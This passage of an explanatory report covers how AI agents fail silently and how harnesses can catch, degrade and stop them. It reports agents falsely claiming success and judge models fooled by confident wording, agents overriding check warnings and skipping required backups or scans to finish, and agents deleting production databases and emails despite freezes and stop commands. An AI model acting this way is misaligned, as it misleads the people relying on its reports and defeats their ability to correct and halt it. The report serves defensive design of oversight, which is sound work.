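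Wu analysed 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the software treated specially. From then on, the software instructed the model to answer with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Another component removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages, as designed, so the owner received no replies. In the 60-day case, the operating system was blocking access to a backup disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal.

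The monitors failed too. A watchdog script was down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. For months, another 67 automated checks had been running an empty command, so they always passed. This was discovered only when a deliberately planted fault set off no alarm.

By Wu's rough count, a person reading the system's output caught about 70% of these failures, with remarks such as "this digest looks shallow". The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks, which are rules about how its parts should be set up. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the governance checks in place at the time would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought of that kind of problem before. The checks added after each incident would wholly or partly block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. Such checks are good at preventing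 repeat failures, but Wu advises against expecting them to predict new ones.

All of this evidence comes from one system on one computer. The system's operator wrote the study and classified the incidents with Claude, an AI model that also helped build the system and drafted the paper. No independent person checked the classification. The 70% figure may be partly due to an unusually attentive owner. It is also weak evidence of how good unit tests are in general, because the sample excludes failures that the tests caught. The sample also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may exceed 60 days.

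### Agents that report success

Wu's system gave its owner false information about the world. Agents also misreport their own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines these false reports of success. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

One of Advani's two sources is AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Test code inspects the databases afterwards to check whether the agent did the task. Agents can also record a status of "success" or "fail" when they finish. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always recorded success, and also excluded runs that ended without a status. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, the agent had recorded success.

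The 75.8% is a share of failed runs, not of all runs, and it comes from old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani's main source covers newer models in 9,876 customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark. Of these, 1,730 failed, and 616 of the failures ended in a false claim of success. That is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

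A common safeguard is to have a second model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several prompts and measured their AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification.

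The judges took confident language as evidence that the work was done. Among runs that had all failed, they rated those in which the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than those in which it falsely claimed success. On AppWorld the judges saw only the list of function calls, so confident prose could not mislead them, but they still scored no better than 0.54. They tended to read a long, complicated list as a sign of completed work, even if the agent had only looked things up.

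Simple statistical classifiers trained on labelled runs did much better, scoring 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. If staff reviewed only the 10% of tau2-bench runs ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Like the judges, it relies on surface patterns. Advani recommends using it to decide which runs people should review first, and checking the database directly where the stakes are high.

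Results from tau2-bench suggest that such a check might reduce false successes. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also inspect and change the state of the device, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail. But this is a single domain with 15 such cases, and it may differ from the others in ways unrelated to checking.

### Warnings that agents override

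An agent can also unknowingly give a wrong answer because a tool gave it a wrong result. Most software services return an error when they can't process a request, but some ignore the part they don't recognise, answer the rest and return a status code that means success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with slightly faulty requests, and 11 of them failed silently at least once. Ten returned the count for the whole collection when a filter's name was wrong, and one such count was 691 times too large.

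Nothing in the reply reveals the mistake, but a few extra requests can. Suppose the invoice agent asks the company's database how many invoices from one supplier are in dispute. The supplier has 40 invoices, of which 12 are in dispute. The harness also asks for the number *not* in dispute and for the supplier's total, and checks that

*N*(disputed) + *N*(not disputed) = *N*(all)

The test counts disputed invoices, undisputed invoices and all invoices. A working database returns 12, 28 and 40, and the first two add up to the third. A database that drops the filter returns 40 each time, so the first two add up to 80 instead of 40. The harness can detect this error without having the correct counts. Records with a missing value can make the test give a wrong result, because it assumes that every invoice is either disputed or not.

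Dip and colleagues then tested what agents do with this evidence. They gave seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 records and planted faults that returned the same wrong number every time. The share of wrong answers depended heavily on who decided what to do about a failed check:

| What happened to a suspect result | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
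| No safeguard | 74.0% |
| A judge model without the check's results could block it | 70.8% |
| The harness warned the agent that the check had failed | 70.1% |
| The harness warned the agent, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The harness withheld the result | 1.7% |

The agents noticed the warnings but usually gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Agents reported the flagged count in 77.4% of cases when the flag came from a judge model that could see the check's results, and in 64.4% when it was a plain warning from an earlier version of the check. Allowing agents to give no answer helped a lot on average, but one model still gave wrong answers in 59% of runs, while another gave none.

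More recent models had the same weakness. Three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without a safeguard and in 0.5% when the harness withheld failed results. A warning alone reduced wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for one model, Sol, but the other two were still wrong more than half the time. These runs took place on an internal platform at Genentech, where the research began, and the company does not allow the logs to be released.

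This safeguard can withhold a wrong count but can't correct it. Under faults, the seven open models using it mostly answered that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On fault-free tasks, accuracy stayed at 84.9%. The check also misses faults that leave the sum intact, such as a search that consistently matches similar words by mistake. On six new fault types, devised after the method was final, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Another version that tried to repair wrong counts recovered more correct ones, but 49 of its repairs were wrong and were labelled as verified, which is arguably worse than no answer.

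### Evidence before an agent may finish

Withholding bad results keeps them out of an agent's answer. A harness can also control when the agent may declare a task complete. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying termination, which requires the agent to first submit a certificate that ordinary code can check.

The certificate lists each answer the task requires, the recorded tool results that support it, and the calculation used to get the answer from those results. If the invoice agent reports that it paid a supplier £4,200 in March, it has to cite the individual payment records and state that it added them up. The code checks that those records exist, come from successful tool calls, and concern the right supplier and month. It then repeats the addition. If any check fails, the agent has to continue working.

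Liu first tested evidence-carrying termination on 36 synthetic tasks, each with eight planted faults, such as a missing answer, a record for the wrong date or a citation of a record that doesn't exist. The agent should not have been allowed to finish in any of the 288 resulting cases. Evidence-carrying termination accepted none of them, while the baseline, the core of an existing completion checker, accepted 252.

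Liu designed the faults to violate the rules that the code enforces, so the score of zero mainly confirms that the code works as written. It doesn't show how the method handles errors that nobody anticipated, or how often such faults occur in practice. The baseline was also weak. It accepted seven of the eight faulty versions of every task, because permissive shortcuts in its code decided each case without using a model. A model that read the full record of each run wrongly accepted only 56 of the 288 faulty versions, though it also rejected half of the 36 fault-free cases.

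A second experiment, which let agents act on a rejection and try again, is more informative. In 66 runs that started from incomplete work, evidence-carrying termination never let an agent finish without support, while the full version of the existing checker did so 40 times. Agents completed about as many tasks properly with evidence-carrying termination, 97 of 132 against 92, but needed on average 0.9 more turns and about 4,700 more tokens (the units of text that models process) per run. The method also made no wrong acceptances on three new fault types, though these were tested in only 18 runs.

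Liu stresses that the certificate shows that the recorded evidence supports an answer, not that the answer is true. If a database silently drops a filter and returns 40 disputed invoices instead of 12, the agent can cite that reply accurately and the certificate will pass. Catching this error requires something like Dip and colleagues' sum check, which tests the evidence itself.

### Checking the invoice run from outside

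These studies support checking an agent's claim against the state of the world outside it, and having code rather than the model act on the result. In the invoice job, when the agent reports that all 500 invoices are paid, the harness fetches the list of outgoing payments from the bank and matches each one to an invoice by amount and account number. The account numbers should come from the company's own supplier register, because an agent that misread an invoice would repeat the mistake in its report.

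The bank's list could itself be incomplete. Dip and colleagues could test 14 databases for this problem, and six returned fewer records than requested without indicating that any were missing. The harness can check for this with another sum, since the opening balance minus the listed payments, plus any money received, should equal the closing balance.

If anything fails to match, the harness marks the job as unfinished, blocks further payment orders and alerts a member of staff. The alert should not travel through the agent or anything the agent depends on. When the message gateway in Wu's system went down, three separate alarms failed, and Wu now requires such alerts to take a route that the gateway can't block. The model can help explain a mismatch but should not be able to dismiss one.

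Much of what agents produce can't be checked against an independent record. No database shows whether a contract summary is fair or whether a news digest describes a real event. A harness can require sources for such claims and check that they exist. Requiring a real article would have exposed the platform crisis. It is harder for code to check whether the text represents its sources fairly. In Wu's study, the owner was best at catching these failures, by setting aside half an hour a week to read what the system had sent.

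## When may a system keep working in a reduced form?

A system doesn't have to stop whenever a check catches a fault. If the service that supplies exchange rates goes down, the invoice agent can still pay the invoices in pounds and leave the foreign ones until morning. This is called graceful degradation. It can look like a silent failure from outside, because in both cases the system keeps running but does less than it should. With graceful degradation, however, the designers have decided in advance what the system may leave undone, and someone is told when that happens.

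### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs better and runs most of the time, but it is too complicated for anyone to verify. When it is about to cause trouble, a monitor hands control to the simple controller, which engineers have verified is safe. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

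*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting method but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete any. A small checker then reads the output once to see whether it is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast program may take. If the output is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list. The final result is correct whatever the fast program does, though it may be late.

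A moving machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's monitor instead checks where the command would lead. It rejects the command if it might make the machine unstable, and otherwise accepts it. His example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been flying for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

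### When the handover has to happen

A monitor that waits until the machine is in danger will switch to the simple controller too late. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller could take over from it and keep the system safe from then on. The monitor checks at fixed intervals, and it must switch if the complex controller could take the system into an unrecoverable state before the next check.

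Suppose the warehouse cart is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s, and its simple controller can only brake, at 1 m/s². The cart needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. One metre from the wall, it is still safe because it hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable.

If the monitor checks every half second, a faulty complex controller could spend that half second accelerating. At 1 m/s², the cart would cover 1.125 metres and reach 2.5 m/s, from which it needs 3.125 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to hand over once the clear distance falls below 4.25 metres. For speed *v*, braking *b*, greatest possible acceleration *a* and time between checks Δ*t*, it hands over when

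clear distance < *v*Δ*t* + ½*a*Δ*t*² + (*v* + *a*Δ*t*)² / 2*b*

As long as the cart starts in a recoverable state, each check ensures that it will still be in one at the next check, so the guarantee holds indefinitely. Checking ten times a second would shrink the limit to about 2.4 metres and let the complex controller work much closer to the wall. The limit can also be smaller if the monitor can read the commands. When they hold the cart's speed constant for the next half second, 3 metres is enough.

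For most machines the calculation is much harder. Yang and colleagues note that the usual methods overestimate where the system might go, which causes unnecessary handovers. They also note that Simplex is not meant to handle hardware failures. If the cart's brakes are worn, its stopping distance is longer than 2 metres and the monitor will act too late. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs in time.

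### Taking tools away from an agent

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industry, cites Simplex as a precedent for treating a capable AI component as untrusted at the point where its output would take effect. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such ideas to agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols.

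Agents face two further obstacles. The cart's monitor can calculate where the cart might be half a second from now, but no formula gives everything an agent might do with its next tool call. And few of the jobs people give agents have a simple, verified program that could take over. Invoices are a partial exception, since an ordinary script could pay those that match an approved purchase order to the penny and leave the rest. Whether the agent or the script pays, a single wrong payment can be unrecoverable, so the harness has to check each payment before it goes out.

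If there is no second controller, the harness can restrict the one it has. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, propose a harness that removes an agent's tools in steps when it detects unsafe behaviour:

| Level | Tools the harness blocks | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Everything |
| 1 | Destructive tools, such as one that deletes a database | Read, write, run programs, use the network |
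| 2 | Network tools as well | Read, write, run programs |
| 3 | Tools that run programs as well | Read and write |
| 4 | Writing tools as well | Read only |

A set of rules gives each tool call a risk score between 0 and 1 before it runs. The harness normally allows calls below 0.3 and blocks those at 0.7 or above. A judge model rates the calls in between as safe, uncertain or unsafe. An "unsafe" rating blocks the call and moves the agent down one level. If the rating is "uncertain", a further prompt is used to check whether the call reflects the user's wishes or instructions that someone planted in the agent's input. If the check points to planted instructions, the harness also restores the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the earlier state. The agent moves back up one level after five safe actions in a row, so returning from level 4 to full access takes 20 safe actions.

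Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, each with no attack and with five kinds of attack. In many of these tasks, the right response is to refuse. The results below are for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-thinking mode, with another model, GPT-4o-mini, judging whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe:

| Agent design | Unsafe, no protection | Unsafe, safety policy in the prompt | Unsafe, SafeHarness | Meaningful responses, before and after SafeHarness |
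|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 95.3%, 94.3% |
| Agent with a critic | 45.0% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 86.5%, 77.9% |
| Agent that learns skills | 62.0% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 95.3%, 95.1% |

These figures are weak evidence for the ladder. Lin and colleagues tested it only together with their input filters, judge models and other safeguards, and a safety policy in the prompt achieved between a third and 70% of the reduction on its own. The tools were simulated, and the single agent took at most five steps per task, which left the recovery rule little chance to operate. Refusals count as meaningful responses, so the last column does not show how much useful work an agent can do at level 3.

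The order in which an agent loses its tools can also cause trouble. At level 2 the invoice agent could no longer send payments but could still write to the ledger, so it might mark unpaid invoices as paid. The company would do better to treat a payment and its ledger entry as one function and remove them together. The rule for returning privileges is also questionable for this agent, because five harmless file reads would restore the network tools, and reading files is no evidence that the agent can be trusted with payments again.

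*JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a series of fallback modes for outages at a remote solar telescope. In normal operation, agents work with a large model over the network. If the connection fails, ordinary code summarises the observations, and the design calls for a smaller local model to take over the decisions, though its developers have not yet benchmarked that part on the station's own hardware. The next fallback is a rule-based program, and the last is manual observation. Separate safety checks apply to every command before the telescope carries it out.

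The telescope's system leaves full operation after three failed connection checks in a row, but a single successful call brings it back. This rule suits a link that is either up or down. If half of all checks failed at random, the system would repeatedly run normally for 14 checks on average, drop to the reduced mode, and return about two checks later. Requiring several successes before the return would prevent most of this switching, but the system would stay in the reduced mode longer after a short outage.

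### Four tests for a reduced mode

Having levels doesn't by itself make a reduced mode acceptable. It should pass four tests:

1. The system announces the reduction to someone who can act on it.
2. The designers fixed its limits beforehand.
3. The required protections still hold.
4. The reduced mode ends, either in recovery or in a stop.

An unannounced reduction is a silent failure, even if every component is working as designed. A log entry helps an auditor afterwards, but it counts as an announcement only if somebody reads it in time. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, handles this sensibly. When some of the agents working on a task fail, it combines the available results and notes which subtasks failed, so the answer includes the warning.

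Agents are unreliable at making such announcements themselves. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an agent that told the user it couldn't search for nearby places and suggested alternatives. Other agents gave polished answers with no sign that they had skipped the tools they were supposed to use. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which tested nine types of fault on 30 tasks, found that how an agent failed depended more on the type of fault than on the model. A better model alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The harness receives the error when a tool fails, so it should attach the notice.

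One form of reduced operation is replacing an unavailable model with a weaker one. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends such fallbacks but says that users should be told when quality drops, and it lists silent degradation among the practices to avoid. *MeshHeal* (2026) creates silent degradation in an experiment on a network of agents. Halfway through 504 tasks, two agents switch from a strong model to a weak one while keeping the same names and declared abilities. Other agents that rely on those declarations therefore have no reason to send them easier work.

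The invoice agent's fallback could pass all four tests. The harness alerts the staff on duty and records which model read each invoice. The weaker model may handle only invoices under £1,000 from known suppliers, because staff have tested it on those. This testing matters because failures stay hidden far more often with some models than with others, as Advani's customer-service data showed. The harness still compares every account number and amount with the company's records. The reduced mode ends once the main model has responded reliably for ten minutes, or otherwise at 6 am, when the agent stops and leaves the remaining invoices to a person.

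A cached answer, a stored copy of an earlier reply, needs more care. Suppose the exchange-rate service is down and the harness returns yesterday's rate. If the reply looks like a live one, neither the agent nor anyone at the company can tell that anything is wrong. Using the stored rate is acceptable if the reply shows the rate's age, the company has set a 24-hour limit in advance, and foreign invoices wait once the rate is older than that.

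Whether an old answer is acceptable depends on its use. The same 24 hours would be too long for a supplier's account number, because the supplier may have changed banks that morning and checking the current number is one of the protections against paying the wrong person.

### When an agent drops a safeguard to finish the job

An agent can also invent an unplanned reduced mode. If a required virus scan fails, for example, it may upload the file unscanned, since this still completes the task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study gave seven models tasks with a required protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database. It compared runs without planted faults, runs with random faults, and runs with faults in the protective step.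 It judged outcomes by inspecting the files, uploads and queries instead of relying on the agents' reports.

Agents lost the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) when the protective step failed, compared with 9 of 247 (3.6%) when faults were random. Part of the gap is because random faults hit the protective step less often. In 39 of the 50 runs that lost the protection, the agent still completed the task, so checking only for task completion would have missed the problem.

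Even in fault-free runs, the agents acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 cases (33.5%). The models also failed in different ways. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it had skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with faults in the protective step. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with those faults. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the overall rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

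Clearer error messages didn't stop agents from dropping the protection. In a second experiment with four models, Ma and colleagues varied whether the failed step reported a failure, an incomplete result or an unknown status. Agents dropped the protection in 30% to 34% of runs with each type of message. In 68 runs, they went ahead with the unprotected action even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did much worse when failures were repeated. It dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the step failed once, and in 20 of 36 when it failed up to three times.

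The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, a framework called ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the action and not to the plan. An agent may change its plan as much as it likes, but ordinary code checks the requirements immediately before every sensitive action. If *O* is the set of requirements for an action, and *U* contains those for which there is no valid evidence at that moment, then the action may go ahead only if

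*U* = {*o* in *O* : no valid evidence for *o*} = ∅

Calling a protective tool doesn't count as evidence, since the call may have failed. Evidence applies only to a specific version of a file or a specific destination, so if the agent edits a document after the scan, the document needs a new scan. A backup made after a file is changed doesn't count either, because the original is already lost. If the dedicated backup service is down, an ordinary copy made before the change is good enough.

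In a separate experiment, 576 of the 864 scheduled runs had enforcement, and all 97 losses of protection occurred in the runs without it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly built gate should prevent all such losses, so the result mainly shows that the code worked. ARGUS protects only actions that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the network could avoid the check.

Completion rates are a better measure of whether a reduced mode is useful. When the protective step failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with a gate that only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 with a gate that also explained which requirements were missing and how to meet them. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The agents had the same tools in both versions, so the improvement came from the guidance. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained little because it already finished nearly all its tasks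 with blocking alone.

Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when someone withdraws permission between planning and action. In 112 scripted cases, a version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier permission rejected none of the actions, while a version that rechecked it rejected them all. A stored permission is also a cached answer, and a system making payments should not rely on one after the authority behind it has ended.

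### The case against reduced modes

Every reduced mode is another version of the system to test, and it usually runs when something else has already gone wrong. If five services can each be up or down, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 31 of them include at least one outage. Designers tend to consider outages one at a time, but AWS warns of recovery mechanisms that work in isolation and fail in combination. In the invoice job, a weaker model or yesterday's exchange rate may be acceptable alone. If both are used at once, the weaker model may misread the currency when the harness has no current rate to help detect an odd amount.

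A system can also enter a reduced mode because of a wrong diagnosis. The Cruise car entered its degraded mode in response to a supposed wheel fault. Driving slowly is reasonable with a faulty wheel, but the car had a pedestrian underneath it and should have stopped completely.

Then there is the danger that nobody ends the reduced mode. Once a system works tolerably without its main component, the repair loses its urgency, and a weaker model may even be cheaper. Meanwhile the system may be running without a spare. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, gives the most common formula for the chance that a component with failure rate λ survives for a time *t*:

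*R*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

If the backup fails on average once every 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails during an eight-hour repair is 1 − e^(−0.008), or about 0.8%. Over a 30-day wait for repair, the chance is about 51%. The software therefore needs to enforce a deadline on the reduced mode, since staff can easily postpone a reminder.

These objections apply most to elaborate ladders of reserve modes, and less to a single reserve mode that is simple and has a long record of use, like the 747's control laws. How much effort such a mode deserves depends on the consequences of a stop. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its makers have to verify a second way of flying it. A stop usually delays the invoice agent by a night, so the agent may need only the script that pays exact matches and holds everything else for a person. Even that script needs its own tests, including one in which the exchange-rate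 service and the main model fail on the same night.

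## How is a stop triggered and carried out?

In the invoice agent's reduced mode, a timer stops the job at 6 am. The agent might also stop itself, a harness rule or a person pressing a button might stop it, or its permission to continue might end when it loses contact with its supervisors. Any of these triggers can fail to fire, so having several is safer. Once a trigger fires, the harness has to carry out the shutdown steps in the right order, or it may leave another payment like number 212.

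### When the agent stops itself

The agent reads each invoice before anyone else does, so it may be the first to come across a problem. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents quit in such situations, using 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. In these tasks, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

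Twelve models ran under three prompts. One of them is counted twice because it ran both with and without extended reasoning. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. The "simple quit" prompt told the agent it could quit at any time. The "specified quit" prompt told the agent it must quit if every available action might cause harm, or if it needed more information and had no safe way to get it. In the Bitcoin example, the baseline agent used the first address. With the simple prompt, the agent noted the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the specified prompt, it quit and asked the user which address was right.

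Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The average changes from the baseline were:

| Prompt | Safety, all 12 models | Safety, six proprietary models | Helpfulness, all 12 models | Helpfulness, six proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple quit | +0.17 | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Specified quit | +0.40 | +0.64 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

Bonagiri and colleagues call the 0.03 loss of helpfulness negligible, but that average includes six open models, five of which quit fewer than 9% of tasks even under the specified prompt. The proprietary models quit more often and lost about 8% of their helpfulness. The loss varied a lot between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks, more than doubled its safety score and lost almost no helpfulness, while GPT-4o quit 58% and its helpfulness score fell from 1.16 to 0.85. The researchers' explanation is that agents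 mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway, which is plausible because most baseline helpfulness scores were only around 1 out of 3.

The safety score is biased towards quitting, because an agent that never uses a tool gets the maximum score. The tools were simulated, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the instruction is easy to add and seems worth adding. It can't be the only trigger, because it works only if the agent detects that it is in trouble. Agents that falsely report success, like those Advani studied, may not detect this.

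### Circuit breakers

A rule in ordinary code can stop an agent that has noticed nothing. A common one is the circuit breaker, a piece of code that sits between a program and a service it calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* gives it three states, named after electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed circuit:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
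- **Open:** after too many failures, the breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the service, and starts a timer.
- **Half-open:** when the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If one fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

AWS suggests, as an example, opening the breaker when 50% of calls fail within 60 seconds or after five timeouts in a row, then probing for recovery every 30 seconds. Suppose the invoice agent requests 20 exchange rates a minute and the service starts returning errors. The breaker opens after about ten failed calls, which takes 30 seconds. The service then receives one trial call every 30 seconds instead of ten calls, which gives it a better chance to recover.

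The same settings would be dangerous for payments, because five timeouts in a row could leave five payments as uncertain as number 212. A breaker on payments should open after the first timeout, and its trial call should not be a payment. Microsoft's pattern allows for a special health check instead. A request for the account balance might be suitable, although it wouldn't prove that payments work.

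A breaker closes automatically because services often recover on their own, but waiting doesn't fix a fault in the agent. If a breaker opens because the agent has sent 40 payments in a minute, the fault will still be there 30 seconds later. Microsoft recommends a manual override for services with unpredictable recovery times, and a breaker that guards against the agent should close only when a person closes it.

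A breaker's coverage should also depend on what it guards against. A company that pays through two banks needs a separate breaker for each bank's failures, so that trouble at one doesn't block payments through the other. But a breaker that guards against the agent should cut off both banks at once.

### Warnings that stop nothing

A check that detects a bad action prevents it only if something acts on the result. If the check detects the action with probability *p*(detect), and a detection leads to a halt with probability *p*(halt), then

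*p*(stopped) = *p*(detect) × *p*(halt)

A check that spots 60% of wrong account numbers and always blocks the payment is far more useful than one that spots 95% but prevents no wrong payments because the harness only logs its findings.

Many agents add the warning to the model's input and let the model decide whether to stop. Wang (2026) found in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* that popular agent frameworks treat safety flags as advice by default and continue with the flagged plan. Dip and colleagues' agents treated suspect counts in much the same way. A stop must not depend on the model's output, because the model may be what is at fault.

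### When a person tries to stop it

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases, covering the years 2016 to 2026. In 453 of them a person was involved at each step, and in the other 242 the agent did more of the work alone. Four of the study's 12 types of failure concern what people could stop or undo:

| What went wrong | Person involved at each step | Agent working more on its own |
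|---|---|---|
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to prevent its effect | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person did not work | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo the action or put it right | 22 | 20 |

An incident can appear in more than one row. The databases contain only publicly reported cases, so Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common each failure is. In one case, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent began deleting the email of a director of alignment at Meta. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200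 emails.

When people did regain control, they generally did so from outside the interface they used to direct the agent. One man's smart speaker started playing loud music at 2 am while he was away. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it went quiet only when police entered his flat and unplugged it. Orders given in advance were no more reliable if they were only text in a prompt. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during an explicit freeze on changes.

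Even a stop button that always works is only as fast as the person pressing it. If the invoice agent makes a payment every 20 seconds and an employee needs five minutes to read the alarm and press the button, another 15 payments go out. Nobody could have reacted fast enough to stop the nine-second deletion. Delaying the action itself is more effective. If the bank holds each payment for 30 minutes, an employee who presses the button after five minutes can still cancel all 15.

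### When contact is lost

A stop command can't reach an agent if the network is down, so the agent's side needs a rule for what happens when contact is lost. One solution is a permission that expires. For example, a company's payment gateway might accept orders only while the agent holds a permission that a control server renews every minute. If the link fails, the permission expires within a minute and payments stop without a stop command. The gateway has to check the expiry because a faulty harness might not.

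The expiry time also determines when a replacement can start. Suppose a permission lasts 60 seconds, the machines' clocks may differ by two seconds, and an order may take 20 seconds to travel from the gateway to the bank. A standby agent should then wait at least 60 + 2 + 20 = 82 seconds after the last renewal. If it starts sooner, the first agent's orders may still be on their way to the bank, and the standby may pay the same invoice again.

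The drawback is that one broken link can stop everything that depends on it, as may have happened in Wuhan. This rule is therefore better suited to invoice processing than to vehicles.

The loss of a regular signal can also start a task, as *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes in its discussion of how to shut down agents under test. The standby invoice agent works this way. If somebody stops the main agent because it is paying the wrong suppliers, the standby detects that the signal has stopped, takes over and may make the same mistake. The shutdown procedure therefore has to disable the standby before it stops the main agent.

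### Slow, pause, isolate or end

Interruptibility means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls they use to do this. This requires stop mechanisms that run outside the agent's reasoning, with system privileges the agent doesn't have. For example, a switch at the payment gateway can meet this requirement, but a setting in a file the agent can edit does not.

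Ending the agent is the most drastic intervention. If the invoice agent starts paying unusually fast, the harness could first slow it to one payment a minute to give staff time to look. If they find something they don't understand, they can pause it. If the amounts are wrong, they should cut it off from the bank, and if they no longer trust the harness, they should end the whole process. The company that runs the agent has to set the thresholds for these responses, because the agent's developer doesn't know what a normal night of payments looks like there.

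*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal survey, describes an AI Kill Switch Act with four separate measures: stopping the model from running, ending access to it, suspending a particular pattern of use, and shutting down the system. The survey found no legal instrument that provides for a halt at several places at once. This gap matters in practice because a program that loses access to one tool may retry, use another tool or find a different route.

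None of these measures reverses what the agent has already done in other systems. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in should be responsible for that, whether it is the company that deployed the agent, its cloud provider or both. In the invoice job, the provider can restore the agent's disk, but only the company can ask a supplier to return a mistaken payment. Unless they agree beforehand who will handle what, each may assume that the other is dealing with it.

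### The order of the steps

Once a trigger fires, the harness should carry out seven steps:

1. **Refuse new work.** The harness takes no more invoices from the queue and sends no more requests to the model. Otherwise the job keeps growing while it is shutting down.
2. **Withdraw the ability to act.** The payment gateway rejects new orders, so the agent can't move money even if the first step failed. The harness keeps permission to read the account.
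3. **Finish or abandon the action in progress.** The harness waits for the bank's reply to the current order. If none comes, it records the outcome as unknown.
4. **Save state.** The ledger has now stopped changing. A copy made earlier would miss the last payment.
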